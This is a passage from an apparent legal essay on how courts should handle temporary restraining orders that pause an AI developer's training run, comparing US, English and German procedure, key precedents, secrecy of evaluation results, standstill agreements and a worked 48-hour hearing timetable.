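Federal Rule 65 doesn't list the papers that an applicant must deliver with a TRO. The state version published by North Dakota Courts requires the applicant to serve the order with notice of the next hearing. In England, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (2025) requires an applicant who obtains an injunction without notice to promise to serve the application, the evidence, the order and a note of the hearing as soon as practicable, unless the judge decides otherwise. The respondent needs the note to know what the applicant's lawyer told the judge orally. Other people who receive the order can ask for the same material.

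An English order made without notice must also normally contain a return date. In Germany, the respondent has to start the next stage by filing an objection (*Widerspruch*) with the court that made the order (Schmidt 2017, *ZPO II Teil 2.1 Einstweiliger Rechtsschutz*). Filing the objection does not suspend the order. The court then holds an oral hearing and gives a judgment, which the losing side can appeal (Bär and Veltmann 2008, *Gerichtliche Entscheidung*). The court can confirm, change or lift the order, or make its decision conditional on security (Lexmea, *§ 925 ZPO*).

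The English system suits a developer better because the hearing takes place even if the developer's lawyers are slow. A further problem in Germany, according to Söllner (2022) in *Die prozessuale Waffengleichheit im einstweiligen Verfügungsverfahren*, is that the ordinary courts never examine the failure to hear the respondent earlier, because they treat the objection hearing as curing it.

In a US federal court, the injunction hearing that follows a TRO issued without notice takes priority over everything on the judge's calendar except older matters of the same kind, according to the text printed by the University of Iowa. If the applicant doesn't pursue its motion at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The respondent can ask the judge to dissolve it sooner, on two days' notice, but two days of idle chips would cost the developer in the worked case $14.4 million, so it should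 ask for a shorter notice period in the same filing.

The judge needs good cause to extend a TRO and must record the reasons. Because two 14-day periods would cost the developer $201.6 million, a full court calendar is a poor reason to extend a pause.

### What the judge can decide

The applicant has to prove its case again at the return hearing, this time against opposition. In the worked case, the judge could then do one of four things:

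- continue the pause as a preliminary injunction, if the logs show a breach and the applicant proves that the last hours of training would do irreparable harm;
- narrow the order, by letting the run finish but keeping the weights unused and in place;
- replace the order with a promise from the developer;
- end the order, if the run is below the limit or the applicant has failed to prove its case.

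Narrowing the order looks like the best choice if the breach is real but the danger lies in the finished model, because the last three days of training add little to that danger.

### When an order runs out

In May 1970 two food companies persuaded a California court to issue a temporary restraining order against a strike by a Teamsters local. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to dissolve the order. He refused on 4 June. The strike had stopped, but the union began another on 30 November, and the judge fined it $200,000 for contempt.

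In *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), the US Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court that the union had not violated the order, because it had expired on 30 May. Federal TROs then lasted ten days, and the judge's refusal to dissolve this one had not turned it into a preliminary injunction. The employers had the burden of showing that they needed an injunction. A judge who wants a longer order must say so clearly and make findings to support it. A TRO made without notice should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer."

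The union's lawyer had learned of the application by telephone and argued against it the same day. The Court considered that this was better than no notice but did not replace a hearing with time to prepare, so the time limit still applied. A developer that joins a hurried video call before a judge pauses its run should likewise get a proper hearing afterwards.

Respondents shouldn't rely too heavily on expiry, however. In 1994 a federal judge in Florida froze the assets of a company called Comcoa, heard seven witnesses over two days, and told both sides that the freeze would continue until he ruled. Comcoa's lawyer, J.B. Grossman, later telephoned the court and learned that it had not issued a preliminary injunction. He decided that the order had lapsed and moved about $92,000 of Comcoa's money into his firm's account. Edmondson (1995) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit in *Levine v. Comcoa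 Ltd* that the freeze had become a preliminary injunction once it ran past the time limit for a TRO. He said Grossman should have appealed, and called his conduct "bad."

The two decisions are compatible, because the judge in *Granny Goose* had never held an injunction hearing. But an engineer can't be expected to work out at midnight on the fourteenth day which case applies. This is another reason for the order to state the hour when a pause ends. If the developer has any doubt, it should ask the judge before restarting.

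An overlong TRO also becomes easier to challenge. Respondents normally can't appeal a TRO, but in *Sampson v. Murray*, also from 1974, the US Supreme Court treated one that had outlasted the limit as an appealable injunction. An appeals court can respond quickly. In *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1972), a judge had forbidden IBM to announce new products around 2 August, under a "temporary restraining order" that could have lasted until September. The Eighth Circuit ruled on 28 July, a week after the order.

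In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the US Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a temporary restraining order that was still within its time limit. A Massachusetts judge had ordered the government to keep paying education grants. Five justices suspended the order three days before it was due to expire, saying that it had "many of the hallmarks of a preliminary injunction". They doubted that the judge had the power to order the payments and noted that the government probably couldn't recover the money. Justice Jackson dissented, saying that such a short order isn't ordinarily appealable and that nothing about this one was urgent.

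A developer protected only by a $1,000 bond could also say that it will never recover its losses. It would have a reasonable argument for appealing a 14-day halt, but a 24-hour pause would end before an appeals court could do much.

### Obeying in the meantime

A developer that thinks the order is unlawful must normally obey it while asking a court to lift it. The main American authority for this comes from the civil rights movement. On the night of 10 April 1963, officials in Birmingham, Alabama, obtained a without-notice order banning marches that lacked a permit. The city's public safety commissioner, Bull Connor, had already told a woman who asked for a permit, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." Martin Luther King and other ministers marched anyway over the Easter weekend. Eight of them each received five days in jail and a $50 fine.

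The US Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) upheld the punishment by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the order raised serious constitutional questions, but said the ministers should have raised them in court before disobeying, and had two days in which to do it. It suggested that the result might differ if an order was "transparently invalid", or if the ministers had gone to court and faced delays. According to the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)*, the Court held the city's permit ordinance unconstitutional two years later.

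Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, wrote that orders of this kind had "a long and odious history". Judges had used them to stop strikes, and a strike had usually failed by the time another court lifted the order. Justice Douglas added that if a person must finish a lawsuit before protesting, the occasion for the protest will have passed.

These objections are strong when an order stops someone from publishing weights just before a legislature votes on whether to ban open release, but weaker when it pauses a training run that the developer can resume from a checkpoint.

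California's state courts don't follow *Walker*. Since *In re Berry* (1968), a person there can disobey an order and argue at the contempt hearing that it was unconstitutional. A developer that tries this and loses will face punishment, and nobody can retrieve any weights it published in the meantime. Developers should obey even in California and ask for a hearing that day.

### Secrets and unfinished tests

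Governments usually want closed hearings because they hold information that the other side is not allowed to see. In an AI case, the developer owns most of the secrets, such as its training methods and logs, and the applicant might learn them at the hearing. American judges already deal with this risk in trade-secret cases by letting only outside lawyers and independent experts read the sensitive documents. The judge can also close part of the hearing, so that the public can learn that a training run used three times the agreed computation but not how the developer designed the model.

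Dangerous details need stricter handling. If a test suggests that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the judge needs to know how much the model helped but doesn't need to see the recipe. An expert could read the full transcript in a secure room and answer both sides' questions about it. The lawyers should keep the transcript out of the electronic court file, which too many people can open.

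A fair hearing is much harder to hold when the applicant's evidence is secret from the developer, for instance because it comes from an intelligence agency. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 allows closed sessions in civil cases for evidence whose disclosure would damage national security. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party, but generally can't discuss the secret evidence with that party after seeing it. In an AI case, the developer's engineers may be the only people who could explain that a suspicious transfer was a routine backup. The judge should at least tell the developer which run, which dates and how much computation the applicant alleges. The judge shouldn't extend an expensive pause because of evidence that the developer can't answer even in outline.

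A neutral expert can settle some of this quickly. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and English judges can order a party to let an independent IT specialist copy data from its devices and online accounts. In the worked case, the expert would compare the engineer's figures for the model's size and training data with the logs of Run 7. The comparison would take minutes, but checking that the logs are genuine could take most of a day. Courts should keep a list of experts who have already declared their ties to developers, because there won't be time to check for ties after an application arrives.

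Tests of what a model can do often take weeks, so they won't be finished for a hearing at 48 hours. The applicant has the burden of proof and shouldn't get a longer pause merely because the tests are incomplete. The judge could let the training run finish, allow the weights to be used only for testing, and schedule a second hearing for the day the results are due.

### Agreeing to a standstill

The two sides can avoid much of this by negotiating a standstill, in which the developer promises not to take certain steps for a fixed time and the applicant stops asking for a contested order. X did something similar in Ireland in 2024, when it agreed within days to stop using disputed data to train Grok.

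In the worked case, the developer could finish the run on schedule and promise that for 14 days it would not release the weights, move them, or use them for anything but testing. It would also promise to give a day's notice before ending any restriction early. The applicant would give up the pause and would no longer need to provide $7.2 million in security for a day of idle chips. Developers usually test a finished model before releasing it, so the two weeks might be only a small burden on this one. If this developer had planned to release the model immediately, it would want a shorter period.

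The parties should ask the judge to turn the agreement into an order. A private letter gives the applicant only a claim for breach of contract, while a developer that breaks a court order risks contempt. The judge should also keep the hearing date while the parties negotiate, because the talks may fail, as they did between xAI and Minnesota.

A standstill can also be unfair. Many of the online sellers sued in Chicago settled because a court had frozen their accounts, and a small AI company might likewise accept bad terms because its chips are sitting idle. It is better to negotiate before the pause begins.

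### The first 48 hours

Suppose the applicant files at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December, with 72 hours of the run left. The judge signs the draft order for Run 7 at 11 a.m. on Tuesday and adds a return hearing for 9 a.m. on Wednesday, two hours before the order expires. The table shows what each side should have done by each stage.

| Hour | Applicant | Developer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | Files its evidence, draft order and security calculation; telephones the developer's lawyers and emails them everything | Assigns a lawyer and an engineer; tells staff to keep all logs | Sets a short video hearing for Tuesday |
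| 6 (3 p.m.) | Proposes a standstill and three possible experts | Answers both proposals; says whether the weights will stay where they are overnight | Considers an immediate order on the weights and logs if the developer won't promise |
| 25 (Tuesday, 10 a.m.) | Presents its case and the weaknesses in it | Gives the best answer it can | Hears both sides briefly |
| 26 (11 a.m.) | Provides security; serves the order and a note of the hearing | Starts saving a checkpoint | Signs the order and appoints the expert |
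| 27 (noon) | Sends the order to the cloud company | Has stopped Run 7 | Stays available for questions about the order |
| 30 (3 p.m.) | Hands over any new evidence | Files its engineer's sworn statement; gives the expert the logs | Decides who may see secret material |
| 38 (11 p.m.) | Corrects any mistakes in its papers | Files its written answer and its actual costs | Reads both |
| 45 (Wednesday, 6 a.m.) | Reads the expert's short report | Reads the same report | Reads it too |
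| 48 (9 a.m.) | Speaks first and proves its case | Answers and questions the witnesses | Holds the return hearing |
| 50 (11 a.m.) | Accepts the result or appeals | Restarts the run unless the judge has continued the pause | Has announced a decision with reasons |

If the judge ends the halt, the chips will have been idle for 23 hours, at a cost of $6.9 million, and the run will finish at 8 a.m. on Friday instead of 9 a.m. on Thursday. If there is good evidence that the developer would copy the weights or delete the logs if warned, the judge could restrict copying and deletion on Monday morning, before anyone telephones the developer. The rest of the timetable would stay the same.

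This schedule is tight, and the hearing could become a formality. One sign would be that the developer receives the main evidence only on Wednesday morning, or that the expert is still waiting for access to the logs. Another would be that the judge asks the developer to prove that the halt should end, or signs an extension that the applicant's lawyers drafted before the hearing. The clearest sign is an extension granted because nobody has had time to read the papers. If the delay is not the developer's fault, the judge should let the pause lapse at 11 a.m. and extend only the light restrictions on the weights and logs until a proper hearing can take place.
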